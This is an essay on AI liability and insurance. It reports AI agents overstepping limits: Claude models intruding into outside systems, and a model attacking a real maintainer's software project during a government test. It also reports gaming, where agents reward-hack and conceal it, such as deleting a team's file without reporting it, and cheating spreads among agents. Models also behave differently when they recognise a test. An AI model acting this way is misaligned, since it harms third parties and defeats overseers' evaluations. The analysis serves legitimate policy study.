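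In *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance* (2026), Henson finds coverage gaps even in policies that do not mention AI. The article deals with mental, emotional and physical harm, such as when a chatbot encourages a teenager to hurt himself. General liability, errors and omissions and cyber policies typically do not cover emotional harm, and they exclude intentional misconduct. They also narrowly define the "occurrence" that triggers payment. The exclusion for intentional misconduct could likewise prevent payment for misaligned behaviour, because an insurer might argue that an AI agent's fraud was intentional even though no person intended it.

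Henson expects specialised insurance to fill the gaps, because new policies have often followed new kinds of liability. In April 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover through Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, launched that July with a plan to combine insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and regular audits. The audits could let it charge careless companies higher premiums.

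The largest developers need much more cover than the market offers. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources thought the true figure was much lower. Anthropic's copyright settlement alone was five times the $300 million figure.

Without insurance, a developer worth billions has more reason to be careful because it must pay claims itself. But a small deployer may have too little money to pay them, and Henson notes that plaintiffs tend to sue defendants with insurance. An insurance exclusion could therefore mean that nobody sues the deployer.

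### The incentive not to look

The threat of liability may also discourage a company from testing its models, since the results can become evidence against it. Ramakrishnan considers this especially worrying because society relies heavily on developers to discover new risks.

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a new model has a flaw that would cost users $50 million. A test costs $1 million and a repair costs $15 million. Testing, and repairing if necessary, costs $5.5 million on average and prevents $15 million of expected harm. But if the developer runs no test, victims will have only a 20 percent chance of proving it was careless. It can then expect to pay $3 million (30 percent × 20 percent × $50 million), so skipping the test saves it $2.5 million on average.

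The usual reply is that testing also helps a developer defend itself, because one that tested its model, fixed what it found and kept good records has strong evidence that it took reasonable care. A court can also treat failing to test as careless in itself. If this raises the victims' chance of winning from 20 to 80 percent, skipping the test costs the developer an expected $12 million, so it will run the test. In this example, the developer will test whenever skipping the test would raise the victims' chance of winning above about 37 percent.

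That reply is convincing for well-known risks, such as outdated tax rates, because a court can point to tests that other companies run. It is less convincing for risks nobody has described yet, because a judge can hardly blame a developer for omitting a test nobody had thought of. The first developer to investigate such a risk therefore takes on a legal risk that the others avoid. Ramakrishnan is mainly concerned with these new and poorly understood dangers. Under strict liability, diligence would be no defence, though a developer would still want to find flaws it could repair cheaply.

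Anthropic's conduct in the summer of 2026 is evidence against the most pessimistic view. After searching about 141,000 records of model activity, the company disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into outside systems in three incidents. It later found a fourth and widened the search to roughly 481 million records, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A first scan flagged 9.2 million of these records for closer review, which found no further cases of similar severity. The company notified everyone affected and agreed to share records with METR, an independent evaluator of AI models.

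The disclosure shows that liability does not always stop a developer from speaking up. But it came nine days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion, when other developers could expect questions about their own tests. A company might also prefer to disclose an intrusion before the victim traces it. Nobody can say how often companies decide not to search, because those decisions leave no public trace.

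### How much cheating varies between models

A company that looks for misbehaviour must also be able to reduce it, and recent tests of reward hacking suggest that it often can. In reward hacking, an AI system satisfies the measure of success without doing the task properly.

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of 20 models in 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space on a shared system. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report doing so. The table shows how often some of the models cheated.

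| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These developers are all American and face much the same liability law, so the law is unlikely to explain such large differences. Their decisions about training and release are a more plausible cause. Models from a single developer also differ widely. For example, Google's Gemini 4 models cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. A developer near the bottom therefore probably has room to improve, and liability could give it a reason to do so.

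The figures are imprecise, with a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers.

A public comparison like this could help a claimant show what a careful developer would have achieved, but it may not settle causation. Suppose an agent running on Gemini 4 Neon deletes a client's files to cheat on a task. If the court takes Anthropic's 4.1 percent as the rate for a careful developer, against Gemini's 8.0 percent, the probability that the loss was avoidable is (8.0 − 4.1)/8.0, or 49 percent, and the claim fails on the balance of probabilities. If it takes OpenAI's 0.8 percent, the probability is 90 percent and the claim succeeds. For Grok 4.7, the probability is above 90 percent on either comparison.

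Insurers could use the same figures to set premiums. If a business runs 10,000 tasks a year and each case of cheating costs it $50, the expected loss is $4,000 at a cheating rate of 0.8 percent and $314,000 at 62.8 percent. Real rates may be very different, because Gray Swan designed its scenarios to reveal cheating.

Cheating also happens outside tests, as Rogero (2026) notes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier rated 41 percent as harmless, 38 percent as involving minor, recoverable losses, and about 20 percent as involving significant losses or worse. The reports are unverified, and people seldom post about agents that work properly, so they do not show how often agents misbehave.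 But if the ratings are roughly right, most incidents that users notice are too small to justify a lawsuit.

### Cheating in teams

A low rate of misbehaviour in one agent may not last when many agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33 percent cheated. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated.

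Catching one agent's cheat did surprisingly little to deter its teammates. After an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat, 34 percent of agents still cheated. Of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated again on new problems with an empty record in front of them, compared with 32 percent of the others.

This makes it harder to decide who should pay. The developer trains the model, but the deployer often decides how many agents to run and what they can see of each other's work. A deployer that leaves rejected cheats in a shared record may cause misbehaviour that the developer's tests of single agents would never reveal. A rule that made only the developer liable would give the deployer no reason to delete those cheats.

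### What training has achieved

Reward hacking is partly a product of training. When a model cheats successfully, the reward reinforces the habit, according to Rogero. Developers can reduce this by fixing faulty tasks and scoring systems, a precaution that liability could plausibly encourage. It is less clear whether they can train a model to behave well in situations they did not foresee.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported some success in reducing misbehaviour in older Claude models. After they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test in which the model itself faced fictional dilemmas. Training models on stories about AI systems behaving well, and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, also helped. Training a model directly on cases similar to the test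 improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits.

That last result matters to courts and insurers because, if they judge a developer's care by its model's score on a known test, the developer can earn a good score by training on similar cases without making the model safer elsewhere. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which reduces this risk. A court could also ask for results from several tests that the developer had not seen in advance.

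Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, was less optimistic. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that only some methods generalized. Together, the two accounts suggest that a developer can spend a great deal on alignment without knowing in advance how much misbehaviour it will prevent.

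### A model that knew better when asked

An incident in July 2026 shows that a model can behave differently in different situations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to compromise a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

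Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as part of the simulation. If that was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident in a simulation with no internet connection. They took a summary of the model's work up to just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person. In some runs the model then continued the task, and in others the researchers asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

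After about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the limits of the test. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people, while the seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack.

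So the attack was probably more than a misunderstanding. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may work less well when the model does long, difficult tasks than when it answers direct questions. They could not test this without more information about the training.

The explicit instruction helped a lot, but a 12 percent failure rate is still high for an attack on a stranger, so a developer could not rely on warnings to the model as its only precaution. The results also complicate Ramakrishnan's proposal for a duty covering models that defraud people, because courts would need evidence of something like knowledge. Lawyers on each side could find evidence for their case, since Mythos 5 gave the right answer when researchers questioned it, but its reasoning during the attack often contained bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated.

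### Doubts about measurement

A developer can respond to liability more sensibly if it can tell whether its precautions work. Precautions are becoming harder to assess because models increasingly recognise tests. Järviniemi and colleagues think Opus 5.5's good result may partly reflect its greater awareness that researchers might be testing its alignment. They left a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, out of the replay because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

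Anthropic's own audits also found, in 43 percent of the records for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32 percent for Opus 5, signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a choice it made. The company says little about whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. If models behave better when they recognise a test, some of the recent improvement in scores may not carry over to ordinary use. Monitors can also miss misbehaviour, so when UK AISI used an AI monitor to count cheating in its own evaluations, it treated the results as minimum figures.

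In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of their training or safeguards. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If a developer cannot tell a safer model from one that only performs well in tests, the threat of liability may lead the developer to spend more without making the model any safer.

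### Precautions that do not depend on the model

A developer or deployer can prevent some harm without changing the model. After the July incident, AISI stopped giving models internet access by default in its hacking tests and strengthened its isolation and monitoring. It made these changes after a public embarrassment, without being sued. Replit's separation of test and live databases likewise prevents an agent from deleting live data when it has no access to the live database.

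Isolation, permissions and monitoring are well suited to negligence law, because courts can check whether a company used them and their cost is usually easy to estimate. Liability would therefore probably improve these precautions more than it would improve what a model has learned. The precautions have limits, since an agent that books travel or pays bills needs access to the internet and to money. A deployer can cap each payment at $500 or ask the user to confirm it, but each confirmation takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.
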